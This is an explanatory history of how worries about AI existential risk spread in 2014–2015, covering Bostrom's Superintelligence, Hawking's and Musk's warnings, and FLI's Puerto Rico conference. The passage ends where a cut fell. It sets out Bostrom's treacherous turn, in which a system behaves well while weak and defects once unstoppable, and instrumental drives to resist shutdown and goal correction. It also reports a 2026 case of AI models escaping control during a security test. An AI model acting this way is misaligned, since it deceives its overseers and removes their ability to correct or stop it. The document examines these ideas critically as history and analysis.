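# How AI existential risk reached the public, 2014–2015: Bostrom's Superintelligence, Hawking, Musk and the Future of Life Institute

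## Bostrom's Superintelligence and the small field it came from

AI existential risk is the hypothesis that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's potential. Versions of the idea go back to the first years of computing. At the beginning of 2014 it was still the concern of a few small institutes, and most AI researchers who had come across it thought it remote or silly. By the end of 2015 it had reached front pages, and researchers were applying for grants to study it. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) was central to that change. Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher at Oxford, argued that people may one day build machines far cleverer than themselves and then fail to control them.

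### The terms

Bostrom had introduced the term "existential risk" twelve years earlier, in *Existential Risks* (2002). He sorted dangers by scope (how many people they affect) and intensity (whether the victims can recover). He reserved the term for dangers that are global and terminal, those that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

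The definition excludes most disasters. A nuclear war between India and Pakistan would not count, because humanity would recover. *Our science-fiction apocalypse* (Labaree, 2014) reported that Bostrom had told a journalist that global warming was "very unlikely" to be existential. But the definition includes outcomes in which people survive with their prospects permanently ruined, and it requires very little evidence, since a risk exists if nobody can yet rule the disaster out. Bostrom counted the first atomic test as an existential risk because some physicists had worried that it might ignite the atmosphere, although that later turned out to be impossible. Calling AI an existential risk in this sense is therefore a much weaker claim than predicting that it will kill everyone, a difference that the looser press phrase "existential threat" tends to obscure.

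In a long list of existential risks from 2002, Bostrom ranked the sudden disasters roughly by probability. "Badly programmed superintelligence" came fourth, behind the misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in. He gave it a single paragraph and an example, in which someone asks a machine to solve a mathematical problem and it turns the solar system into a calculator, killing the person who asked. Bostrom later began a book on existential risks in general. According to Khatchadourian's New Yorker profile, *The Doomsday Invention* (2015), the AI chapter kept growing while the others came to seem less compelling, until Bostrom pasted it into a file of its own.

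Four more terms recur in the debate. Human-level AI is a machine that can do about everything a human mind can. A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. An intelligence explosion is the rapid rise in ability that might follow once machines can improve their own design. The phrase comes from I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing. Good wrote in the 1960s that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The control problem is how to meet that condition by making sure that a superintelligence does what its makers intend.

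### The institutes, and a panel of sceptics

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 to study humanity's large-scale prospects. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which Eliezer Yudkowsky had started in 2000 as the Singularity Institute, worked on the theory of safe superintelligent machines. The astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012. The Oxford Martin School reports that Tallinn put millions into research on the control problem. The physicist Max Tegmark, Tallinn and others founded the non-profit Future of Life Institute (FLI) in 2014.

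These people knew one another, and several had a past that hurt their standing with scientists. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had both belonged to the Extropians, an online group of transhumanists, who hope that technology will end ageing and remake the human mind. As late as 2014, someone announced Bostrom's new book on the group's mailing list.

The AI profession had looked at the subject once and set it aside. In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main association of AI researchers, set up a panel on long-term AI futures. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists twenty-five participants, none of them from the Oxford or the Californian institute. They included Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni, who both later argued publicly against the alarm. Most of the panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar, California,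 where biologists had discussed the hazards of gene-splicing in 1975.

Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about large-scale loss of control. The subgroup on long-term questions suggested that researchers should tell the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were. Yet some panelists also wanted more work on what "intelligence explosion" meant and how likely one was. These recommendations are hard to reconcile, because if nobody had defined an intelligence explosion well enough to assess it, there was little basis for confidence that it was improbable. One panelist, David McAllester, told Khatchadourian that claiming 99 per cent certainty of fifty safe years "feels like hubris to me".

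The interim report does not use the term "existential risk". Its chairs wrote of "radical outcomes", which they associated with futurists and science-fiction authors. Bart Selman of Cornell, who co-chaired the panel, later recalled in his slides *Intelligence Explosion* that members had found the warnings alarmist and had noticed that they came from outside AI. He added that a good fraction of researchers had changed their minds within about five years, mainly because machines had begun to see and hear. The panel's one lasting result was the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, which Horvitz (2014) traced back to it in a paper of the same name.

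### April 2014 to December 2015

- April 2014: Stephen Hawking and three other scientists publish an article against complacency about superintelligent machines.
- 3 July 2014: Oxford University Press publishes *Superintelligence* in Britain.
- Early August 2014: Elon Musk recommends the book on Twitter and compares AI with nuclear weapons.
- 3 September 2014: The hardcover comes out in the United States, and Bostrom begins a tour there.
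- October 2014: Musk tells an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that AI may be humanity's biggest existential threat.
- 2 December 2014: Hawking tells the BBC that full AI could end the human race.
- Early January 2015: FLI gathers AI researchers and their critics in Puerto Rico.
- Mid-January 2015: FLI publishes its open letter on "robust and beneficial" AI, and Musk pledges ten million dollars for research.
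- July 2015: FLI announces the first grants from Musk's money.
- 23 November 2015: The New Yorker prints its profile of Bostrom.
- 11 December 2015: Musk, Sam Altman and others announce OpenAI, a laboratory that is to develop AI for everyone's benefit.

### The argument, followed through one factory

Bostrom's best-known illustration is an AI system whose manufacturer gives it a single goal, to make as many paperclips as possible. The example is useful because it depends on every premise of his argument, and people remember it partly because it sounds like a joke.

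The argument starts from the claim that human-level AI is possible, which Bostrom does not rest on any one technique. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review in the journal *Futures*, explains that he considers several routes to intelligence beyond the human level, including software, the emulation of human brains on computers, genetic enhancement and brain–machine interfaces, and judges AI the most plausible. He was cautious about dates. Surveys of experts gave human-level AI a fair chance by mid-century. On his website, Bostrom now calls the birth of superintelligence "presumably not very far off". In the factory example, human-level AI is the stage at which the system can do the work of the managers, the engineers and the buyers.

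Next comes speed. Bostrom treats the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as a fraction: optimization power, meaning the effort that goes into improving the system, divided by recalcitrance, meaning how hard it is to improve. If I stands for intelligence, O for optimization power and R for recalcitrance, then

dI/dt = O / R.

As long as human engineers do the improving, O depends on how many of them there are. Beyond what Bostrom calls the crossover point, the system does most of the improving itself, so O rises with I. If R then stays constant, growth is exponential, because every gain speeds up the next. If R rises in proportion to I, the two cancel out and progress is steady. If R rises faster still, progress slows down. Whether the equation predicts an explosion depends on how hard further improvement turns out to be at around the human level. Bostrom thinks a slow rise is possible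 and a fast one is likely enough to plan for. The paperclip system redesigns itself because a better planner finds more ways to make paperclips.

If an AI system went from human level to far above it in weeks, a rival project a few months behind would have no time to catch up. Bostrom calls the resulting lead a decisive strategic advantage, one large enough for a single project to get its way across the world. He also argues that good behavior in the laboratory is poor evidence of good goals, so developers could not rely on watching a system while it is weak and switching it off if it misbehaves. A clever system with the goal of making paperclips would cooperate at that stage, because cooperation would be the surest way to make more of them, and would change course only when nobody could stop it. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn.

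Bostrom argues that a highly intelligent machine could keep pursuing a stupid goal, because more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. Brundage gives the example of someone as bright as Einstein whose one aim in life is to count blades of grass, which is odd in a human being but contains no contradiction. The factory system may understand perfectly well that its owners never wanted the whole world turned into paperclips, but none of its goals gives it a reason to act on their wishes.

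The companion claim is instrumental convergence. Certain intermediate aims will usually help a system achieve its final goal, whatever that goal is: staying in operation, keeping its present goal, becoming more intelligent, improving its technology and acquiring resources. A machine built to make paperclips would make none if it were switched off, so it would resist being switched off. It would make fewer if its goal were changed, so it would resist correction too. It would also seek metal, energy and computers without limit. Giving a system a modest target helps less than one would hope, as Katja Grace explains in *Superintelligence 12*, part of an online reading group on the book. A system whose goal is to have exactly ten paperclips can always use more resources to become a little surer that there are ten.

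Together, the premises lead to a world in which the machine takes apart the farmland, the cities and eventually the people, without hating any of them. Bostrom concludes that such an outcome is the default, the result to expect unless people make a special effort to prevent it. Goals that sound kinder can fail in the same way. Brundage repeats an example from Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong, in which an AI told to keep people "safe and happy" seals them in concrete coffins on heroin drips.

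Bostrom spends the rest of the book on possible solutions. One group of methods limits what the system can do, for instance by sealing it off from the world or installing tripwires that shut it down. The other is meant to give it good goals from the start. Bostrom also considers an "oracle", which only answers questions, and a "genie", which carries out a command and waits for the next, and he finds that neither is as safe as it looks. A ten-year retrospective in Quillette (2024) counts the custom versions of ChatGPT that OpenAI released in November 2023, which users could link to actions, as genies in Bostrom's sense.

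### Would one machine pull ahead?

The premises about speed and the decisive lead drew the most substantial criticism. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Brundage quotes, argued that "intelligence" is only a name for being good at many mental tasks through many good mental modules, so that "there's no one place to improve it". He held that innovation in AI, as elsewhere, comes from many contributors, and he could see no plausible way for one project to improve vastly faster than the rest of the world together. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, suspected that intelligence might run into a wall of growing complexity, which in Bostrom's terms means that recalcitrance climbs steeply. Grace found surprisingly little evidence that money spent on a technology predicts how quickly it improves.

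Bostrom's reply depends on the narrow range of human intelligence. He told Khatchadourian that the brains of a village idiot and a scientific genius are "almost identical". A slight difference in the machinery makes an enormous difference in what it can do. Researchers might therefore work for decades to bring AI to the level of a mouse and then a chimpanzee, without alarming anybody, and then pass through the whole human range in almost no time.

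This is a better reply to Bengio than to Hanson. If small changes to a brain matter so much, it would be a strange coincidence if the limit on intelligence were just above the cleverest humans. But a step that is easy for the first laboratory is also easy for the second, and the comparison of brains doesn't show why the leader should leave everyone else behind. If Hanson is right, the argument can no longer rely on a single all-powerful machine, but its claims about goals still hold. A world with many capable systems, each pursuing something its makers did not quite intend, has its own control problem. Brundage similarly finds the book useful for designing weaker systems, even if no dominant superintelligence ever appears.

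### From a university press to The New Yorker

*Superintelligence* seemed unlikely to become a popular success. It is dense, and Bostrom warns in it that many of its points are probably wrong. Early reviews were respectful and a little wary. Clive Cookson of the *Financial Times* saw "no doubting the force" of the arguments but complained of opaque language. The newspaper put the book at the top of its summer science reading list (MIRI, 2014). *The Economist* thought much of the book was speculation built on plausible conjecture, but still found it valuable because the arrival of a second intelligent species would deserve hard thought even if it seemed remote.

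Bostrom's September tour took him to Microsoft's research laboratory, Google's headquarters and MIRI, and to an evening in Boston with FLI and a Harvard student group (Future of Humanity Institute, 2014). The tour also included public events, and the one at Town Hall Seattle sold out. Gates and Musk both recommended the book, which brought it to the attention of people who would never have read it.

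It is harder to establish how well the book sold. Accounts of its success often cite seventeenth place on the New York Times list of best-selling science books for August 2014. That ranking may well be right, even though the American hardcover was not published until 3 September, according to the American publisher's NetGalley listing and a copy of Amazon's *Superintelligence* page from 11 September. The Amazon page also carries a review dated 25 August from a verified buyer of the Kindle edition, so Amazon was already selling the e-book in August. Those sales, perhaps with some early or imported hardcovers, could explain the ranking if the Times counted them. Still, Khatchadourian's phrase "a Times best-seller" will suggest more to most readers than seventeenth place on a specialist list. In the middle of the tour the book ranked number 1,284 among all books on Amazon, which is very good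 for a philosopher with a university press but far from a mass audience.

The same page carries five endorsements, from Rees, Tegmark and the AI researcher Stuart Russell among others, and none of them uses the words "existential risk". Russell calls the impact of AI perhaps the most important issue the human race has faced, and Rees writes of an "AI takeover", in quotation marks. Two ordinary customers come closer to the phrase. One, who says he is a professor of AI, writes of "existential dangers", and the other of a "potential existential threat".

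Many more people met the argument in newspapers than in the book, often in a distorted form. Brundage complains of several opinion pieces that claimed to refute Gates and Musk by pointing out how limited AI was at the time. Bostrom had never denied those limits. He argued that highly intelligent machines might be decades away, and that keeping them safe was hard enough to justify serious research already. Listing what robots could not do in 2015 does not refute that claim. A critic would have to show that the control problem is easy or that it can safely wait.

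Other accounts erred in the opposite direction. Miles's article, *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says*, described two possible futures, one of them splendid, but the headline mentioned only the bad one. Even careful summaries make the claim sound more certain than it is. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, the philosopher Gregor Betz's map of the argument, preserves the hedges by calling an intelligence explosion "a serious possibility" and catastrophe "a plausible default outcome" of one. Quillette's outline calls the default "(very likely) doom". It also explains "orthogonal" goals as goals that conflict with humanity's, but the thesis is only that a machine's intelligence does not determine its goals. If Quillette's reading were right, hostility would be built in and there would be little point in working on control. Bostrom shared the blame for the gloom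 with journalists. He had called a chapter "Is the default outcome doom?" and compared humanity to small children playing with a bomb.

Brundage's own criticism was that the closing chapters on what society should do, though lucid, were abstract. For example, Bostrom urges competing AI projects to cooperate but says little about how to achieve this in a market economy.

Khatchadourian's New Yorker profile of November 2015 gave the ideas their longest treatment for general readers. He found parts of the book too speculative to take seriously, and he included critics such as the technologist Jaron Lanier, who thought the whole dispute was really about religion. He also reported that confident forecasts had been failing badly. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio of MIT had said that machines would need at least twenty more years of research to describe the content of an image. A month later Google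 announced a system that wrote captions for photographs, though Poggio replied that it did not understand what it saw.

The profile ends in London, where Bostrom addressed a hall of AI researchers at the Royal Society. He began by assuring them that it would be tragic if machine intelligence never reached its full capacity. One researcher objected that people cannot even control computer worms. Bostrom answered that some people think the problem is hopeless and others think it will solve itself, and that both views conveniently excuse everyone from making an effort. Khatchadourian noticed that Bostrom avoided talk of existential risk. Khatchadourian gives no reason, but Bostrom had said earlier that cranks had long occupied the topic and that academics kept away for fear of looking like cranks themselves, which may explain his caution.

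## The public warnings of Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk

Stephen Hawking warned the public about superintelligent machines more than two months before Bostrom's book came out. He wrote the warning with Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, a Nobel laureate in physics at MIT. Their article, *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines* (2014), appeared in the Huffington Post in April, on the opening weekend of *Transcendence*, a film about a scientist who becomes a superintelligent machine. The four feared that people would dismiss the real subject along with the film, and thought that doing so could be "our worst mistake ever". The Independent published a lightly edited version, *Stephen Hawking*, on 1 May.

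### Hawking's case, from the cinema to Reddit

The article argues that machines can in principle surpass people, because no law of nature prevents matter from computing better than the human brain does. Such machines could set off an intelligence explosion. They might outsmart financial markets, invent faster than human researchers, manipulate political leaders and develop weapons that nobody understands. The four wrote that the effect of AI depends in the short term on who controls it, and in the long term "on whether it can be controlled at all".

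The first two steps are real arguments, but they establish only what is possible. The article introduced the list of powers with "One can imagine" and gave no reason why a machine would use them against people.

Their best-known passage compares AI to a message from aliens. If a superior civilisation sent word that it would arrive in a few decades, they asked, would people just reply "OK, call us when you get here"? They thought the world was doing more or less that about AI. The comparison is fair about preparation, since nobody would wait for proof that the visitors were hostile before starting to plan. But it also assumes that superhuman AI is coming within decades, which many critics disputed. The only evidence they offered for this was recent successes, such as self-driving cars, a computer's victory at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and the digital assistant Siri.

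The words "existential risk" occur once in the article, in the name of the Cambridge centre, which it lists with Bostrom's institute, MIRI and FLI as the few places doing serious research. Hawking, Russell and Tegmark certainly knew the term, since all three sat on the centre's advisory board (Faculty of Philosophy, Cambridge, 2014). The article instead uses the phrase "the best or worst thing to happen to humanity", perhaps because a filmgoer needs no definition to follow it.

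The Atlantic noted that the article drew little response at first. By October, The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to 'summoning the demon'* referred to an essay by Hawking that "made waves this spring". The Independent's headline may have helped, since it named only Hawking and attributed to him a quotation, about whether people were taking AI seriously enough, that does not appear in the text.

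Hawking made his most famous remark about AI on 2 December 2014. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* reports that he was answering a question about the new software he used to communicate. Intel had built the system with help from SwiftKey, a British company whose program learned how Hawking thought and suggested his next word. Hawking replied that such primitive AI had already proved very useful, but that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". He said it would "take off on its own" and redesign itself faster and faster, and people, limited by slow biological evolution, would be "superseded".

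The BBC's quotation begins with "The development of full artificial intelligence". In a longer version from the news agency AFP, carried by Space Daily (2014), Hawking says "I think" before those words. AFP also compared the scenario to the *Terminator* films, but Hawking did not make that comparison in the words it quoted.

Hawking asserted the takeoff in this interview without arguing for it. His remark about evolution is a weak argument, because people have long become more capable by writing things down and building tools, including AI, rather than by evolving biologically. To show that people could not keep up, Hawking would have needed to show that machines improve faster than people who use machines. "Superseded" is also vague, since it could mean dying out, as Neanderthals did, or losing work to machines, as typists did.

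For a more optimistic view, the BBC quoted Rollo Carpenter, who created the chatbot Cleverbot. Carpenter expected people to stay in charge for "a decently long time" and bet that AI would be a positive force. But he also said nobody could know whether a machine cleverer than people would help them, ignore them or "conceivably" destroy them. By Bostrom's broad definition, Carpenter was describing an existential risk, though he thought it less likely than Hawking did.

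Hawking gave a better argument in October 2015, when he answered questions on Reddit. Tegmark (2015) reprinted the exchange in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* for FLI, whose scientific advisory board Hawking had joined. A teacher of AI described having "The Terminator Conversation" with every class, arguing that the media exaggerated the dangers and that the real one was the old problem of complex code behaving unpredictably in rare cases. Hawking answered, "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence." He argued that a superintelligence would be extremely good at achieving its goals, and that we would be in trouble if those goals differed from ours. He compared it to someone who floods an anthill to build a hydroelectric plant, without hating ants.

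This summarizes Bostrom's argument about goals in a few sentences and answers the teacher well, but it does not show that the goals will differ, which Bostrom takes several chapters to argue. Hawking was also careful about dates. Quartz's *Stephen Hawking* includes his advice to distrust anyone who was sure that human-level AI would, or would not, arrive within the reader's lifetime. The press repeated his example of the ants more than his caution. The Independent's *Stephen Hawking*, published in October 2015, told readers that machines "could kill us because they are too clever".

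### Musk, from Twitter to MIT

Elon Musk first warned about AI while explaining why he invested in it. In June 2014 he told CNBC that he invested in AI companies to "keep an eye on what's going on", because he saw a potentially dangerous outcome. Fortune (2017) quoted another remark he made that year: "There have been movies about this, you know, like Terminator". Musk had invested in DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014. He, Mark Zuckerberg and the actor Ashton Kutcher had also taken part in a $40 million investment in Vicarious, a company trying to build an artificial brain.

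The investor Roger McNamee disagreed with Musk on CNBC. The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?* reported that McNamee called worrying about AI "irrelevant" compared with mass surveillance and unwinnable wars. He thought people would probably ruin the planet long before anyone got AI to work. AI began to work much sooner than he expected, but his complaint about priorities is harder to dismiss, because Musk never explained how he weighed AI against other dangers.

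On 2 August 2014, Musk recommended *Superintelligence* on Twitter. "We need to be super careful with AI", he wrote, calling it "Potentially more dangerous than nukes." In another post he hoped that humanity was not just the "biological boot loader for digital superintelligence" (a boot loader is a small program that starts a larger one), but added that this looked increasingly probable. In the tweet about Bostrom's book, Musk gave no argument of his own and relied on the book to make the case. Newcomb (2014), in *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons*, reported for ABC News that Musk feared AI most, ahead of nuclear war, although Musk had written "potentially" and had not ranked his fears.

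On 24 October 2014, Musk spoke at a symposium for the centenary of MIT's aeronautics department, where an audience member asked whether he planned to enter the field of AI and whether it was close to being ready. Musk said people should be very careful with AI: "If I had to guess at what our biggest existential threat is", it was "probably that". He was increasingly inclined towards "some regulatory oversight, maybe at the national and international level", to stop people doing something very foolish. His next remark made the headlines: "With artificial intelligence we're summoning the demon". He compared this to stories in which a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control the demon, and said it "doesn't work out". When the questioner joked that there would be no HAL 9000, the murderous computer of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, on the way to Mars, Musk said that HAL was a puppy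 dog by comparison.

The answer begins a little over an hour and seven minutes into the recording. The Daily Dot and Silicon Republic transcribed the sentence about oversight in the same words, and so did Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014), whose reporter was in the room. Other outlets changed it or dropped it:

- The Oxford Martin School's *Tesla boss Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence development is 'summoning the demon'*, a copy of The Independent's report, leaves it out altogether.
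- Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*, had Musk calling for an international regulatory framework.
- Digital Trends' *Elon Musk warns MIT students against 'summoning the demon' of AI* adds that the oversight was to prevent machines from "enslaving humanity", words that appear in none of the transcripts.

Most retellings dropped Musk's "increasingly inclined" and "maybe," which had shown that he was guessing. Digital Trends also reported that Musk wanted nothing to do with AI, although he already had investments in it. He had not answered the first half of the question, which was about his own plans.

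Musk used the phrase "existential threat" without defining it. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk quoted him accurately on its website but used its own term, "existential risk", in the title. Judging by the context, Musk probably meant something like extinction. But his point was which danger is the biggest, and Bostrom's term does not imply any ranking.

### What the demon gets right

The story of the summoner resembles the control problem in one respect. The man with the pentagram summons a demon more powerful than himself, and he trusts his method of containing it because he has never had to test that method on a real one. Bostrom makes the same criticism of developers who would rely on isolating a superintelligence from the world.

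Musk's demon metaphor is also misleading because a demon is evil before anyone summons it, whereas the paperclip machine has no malice. Hawking's remark about competence and malice could serve as a correction to Musk, who later made the same point himself. Analytics India Magazine quotes him comparing AI to a road crew that comes across an anthill: "we don't hate ants, we're just building a road".

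A summoner also has no say in a demon's character, whereas developers have at least some say in an AI system's because they design and train it. Half of Bostrom's proposed solutions depend on that influence and have no equivalent in the story. The story leaves little for a safety researcher to do, since precautions such as holy water always fail in such stories and the sensible response is not to summon the demon. Less than three months later, Musk pledged ten million dollars for research on safe AI, so he evidently did not accept everything his image implied.

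### The deleted forecast

In November 2014 a comment by Musk appeared briefly on Edge.org, a website for scientists and intellectuals, below an essay by Jaron Lanier. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years* reported its deletion and a confirmation from Musk's spokespeople. According to SlashGear's *Elon Musk's Private Warning On AI*, Musk had meant the message to be private.

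"The risk of something seriously dangerous happening is in the five year timeframe", Musk wrote, or ten years at most. His evidence was that progress was close to exponential, and that nobody without "direct exposure to groups like Deepmind" could have any idea how fast it was. Readers had no way to check this. It has some value as testimony from an investor who had seen things others had not, but it isn't an argument. In the full text, preserved in *Musk on AGI Timeframes*, he also credited the leading companies with taking great steps on safety and wrote that they believed they could keep bad superintelligences from escaping into the internet.

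Musk's five-year timeframe ended in November 2019 and his ten-year limit in November 2024. If he meant a catastrophe or an escaped superintelligence, the forecast failed. If he meant a serious loss of control on a smaller scale, he was early by less than two years. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its most advanced models had hacked a start-up and escaped human control during a security test, as The News International's *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (2026) reported. His wording allows either reading, and because he forecast only "the risk of something" happening, he might have been right even if nothing had happened.

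Reese, one of Musk's critics, looked back at the comment in *Elon Musk Predicted Artificial Intelligence Would Be 'Seriously Dangerous' by 2019* and said the AI of the movies was "a century or more away". Musk's guess about the pace now looks much closer than Reese's.

In January 2015 Bill Gates also told Reddit users that he was "concerned about super intelligence" and did not understand why some people were not. He said much the same on Reddit a year later, and Hutt (2016), in *Bill Gates on Reddit*, reported that he agreed with both Musk and Hawking. In February 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to "the continued existence of humanity", which matches the extinction half of Bostrom's definition of existential risk. By the end of that year, Altman and Musk were both working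 to build such intelligence.

### OpenAI, xAI and the question of motive

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. The New York Times (2018) described its explicit goal as creating superintelligence with safeguards. In April 2026, Musk told a jury in Oakland that he had argued in 2015 with Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, who predicted that AI would bring utopia. When he objected that Page was not taking the risks seriously, Musk said, Page called him a "speciesist", someone who favours humans over the digital life of the future. Musk called that insult "the reason OpenAI exists". Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, adds that Musk and Altman had spent weeks discussing their fear of AI controlled by profit-seeking giants, especially Google.

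This is Musk's account of a private conversation. Even if it is accurate, the quarrel cannot be the source of his worry, because he had been voicing it in public since June 2014. It might explain why he responded to that worry with a rival laboratory.

By 2017 OpenAI's founders had concluded that a non-profit could not raise enough money, and they discussed a commercial arm. Musk, who had given at least 38 million dollars, wanted to be chief executive with majority control. He lost the struggle and left in 2018. In March 2023 he signed an open letter from FLI asking laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful systems for six months. In July he launched his own company, xAI. Fortune (2023) reported the launch alongside his earlier complaints about companies that profit from AI. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, alleging that it had betrayed its founding mission.

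At the trial, OpenAI's lead counsel, William Savitt, did not dispute that AI was dangerous. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* reports that Savitt implied through hours of questioning that Musk worried more about AI when someone else was in charge. Musk testified that keeping AI from "killing us all" meant keeping it away from anyone trying to make money on it, but he acknowledged that xAI was a for-profit company. He seemed to know little about OpenAI's safety work, and when Savitt asked about its "safety card", he replied, "Why would it be a card?" Axios added that xAI's chatbot, Grok, had posted racist messages and generated explicit images of children, though nobody had yet raised this in court.

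Most of the evidence that Musk was sincere is older. When he gave the warnings of 2014, his stakes in AI were small compared with his car and rocket businesses, and alarming people about AI did not obviously help him sell cars or rockets. He then gave away tens of millions of dollars. He also testified that he had warned "anyone and everyone", including President Obama in 2015, and that his brother had called the warnings a buzzkill. Savitt asked whether anyone but Musk had ever claimed that the meeting with Obama was about AI safety.

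The jury settled none of this because it found, after deliberating for less than two hours in May 2026, that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

The two readings are more compatible than the lawyers' arguments required. A man who believes that AI could kill everyone, and who trusts himself more than he trusts Page or Altman, has a sincere reason to want control of it. He would behave much like a man who only wanted control. It counts against Musk that, once he had his own laboratory, its safety measures were no better than those of the people he accused. These doubts about motive don't apply to Hawking, who made much the same claim and had no AI company.

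### "Enjoy the ride"

In July 2026 Musk told Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of The Economist, that AI might exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years and that people were unlikely to be in control in ten. In the transcript, *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), he compared humans to chimpanzees who cannot expect to be in charge. He said his philosophy now was "Let's enjoy the ride". He said he could not stop AI, and that even if there were a stop button, people probably should not press it, because the most likely outcome was abundance for everyone. He conceded that founding OpenAI had unintentionally sped AI up.

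Minton Beddoes reminded Musk that he had once put the chance of killer robots wiping out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent. According to a summary published with the transcript, he stood by the figure. In the conversation, however, he said only that the risk was "not zero", and when she pressed him on the number he talked about the heat death of the universe.

A month later he told staff at Cursor, a software company that SpaceX had bought, that uncontrollable AI was inevitable and that SpaceX therefore had to build it first. (SpaceX had by then taken over xAI.) Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, objected that if nobody can control the result, it hardly matters who builds it. One possible reply is that the first builder might at least shape the AI's goals, but Landymore found no such argument in the reports of Musk's remarks.

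On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, published an essay urging the industry to slow down. He cited the danger of AI improving itself faster than companies could control it, and recent cyberattacks by OpenAI's models (Murphy 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Musk wrote "Dario is right", though seven weeks earlier he had doubted that anyone should press a stop button.

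The hacking incident may have changed his mind, since he recorded the July interview the day before OpenAI disclosed the incident. He had also told Minton Beddoes that Anthropic was ahead of everyone. A slowdown usually appeals more to those who are behind, though in this case the leader had proposed it.

Musk also reposted his 2014 tweet about nuclear weapons, adding only that it was twelve years old. Карымова (2026), in *Маск напомнил о своем давнем предупреждении об угрозе искусственного интеллекта*, reported in the Russian state outlet Vesti that he was recalling his earlier remarks about AI's "existential risks", a phrase that does not appear in the tweet.

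## The Puerto Rico conference and the open letter

While Hawking and Musk were warning the public, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) was preparing a quieter response, a research programme meant to let ordinary AI researchers take part without first accepting that machines might end humanity. In FLI's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, co-founder Jaan Tallinn compared building advanced AI to launching a rocket. The first challenge is acceleration, he said, but once the rocket picks up speed, its builders also have to think about steering. Researchers could accept this image more easily than Musk's demon because a rocket's builders want it and can learn to steer it.

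### Three days in San Juan

FLI held its first conference, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. The programme, which FLI later published in *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), lists a scientific committee of eleven, none of them from MIRI or Bostrom's institute. Most members built AI systems or taught the subject, including Stuart Russell, Peter Norvig of Google and the three founders of DeepMind. Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, who had chaired the sceptical AAAI panel of 2008–09, were also on the committee.

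Tallinn paid for the meeting. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) counts 79 participants, and Conn (2015), in *2015*, FLI's review of the year, rounds this to about 80. FLI admitted no journalists and applied the Chatham House Rule, under which people may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. After an opening morning with one talk on each theme, there were four long sessions:

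- **Economics:** Andrew McAfee of MIT, James Manyika of the consultancy McKinsey and Michael Osborne of Oxford spoke on how to gain the wealth that AI might bring without wrecking the labour market. Robin Hanson, the critic of Bostrom's account of speed, sat on the panel.
- **Human-level AI:** Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Dileep George of Vicarious and Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon discussed whether and when it would arrive.
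- **"Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?":** Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk gave the talks. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Shane Legg of DeepMind were among the panelists.
- **Law and ethics:** The psychologist Joshua Greene, Heather Roff, who studies autonomous weapons, and the lawyer David Vladeck spoke on liability, military systems and how to make machines do what people want.

The organisers asked the speakers on human-level AI to leave questions about machines' goals and ethics for the afternoon, so participants reached the most contentious subject after a day and a half of talk about jobs and feasibility, with breaks for discussion on the beach. The phrase "existential risk" appears in the programme only in the name of the Cambridge centre, which helped to organise the meeting. In the booklet of participants' biographies, *The Future of AI* (2015), it describes the work of Bostrom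 and his colleague Stuart Armstrong.

The rule on attribution may have made participants franker, but it also means outsiders cannot check how far they agreed. Nate Soares of MIRI recalled in the institute's *An Astounding Year* (2015) that he had arrived expecting to defend the idea that superintelligent machines were a serious risk. Instead, he found a "rapidly-formed consensus that many challenges lie ahead". This fell well short of agreement about superintelligence, and Soares badly wanted the meeting to succeed. According to Conn, few AI researchers had been thinking about safety before the conference, and essentially everyone there had signed FLI's open letter by the end.

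### The letter, paragraph by paragraph

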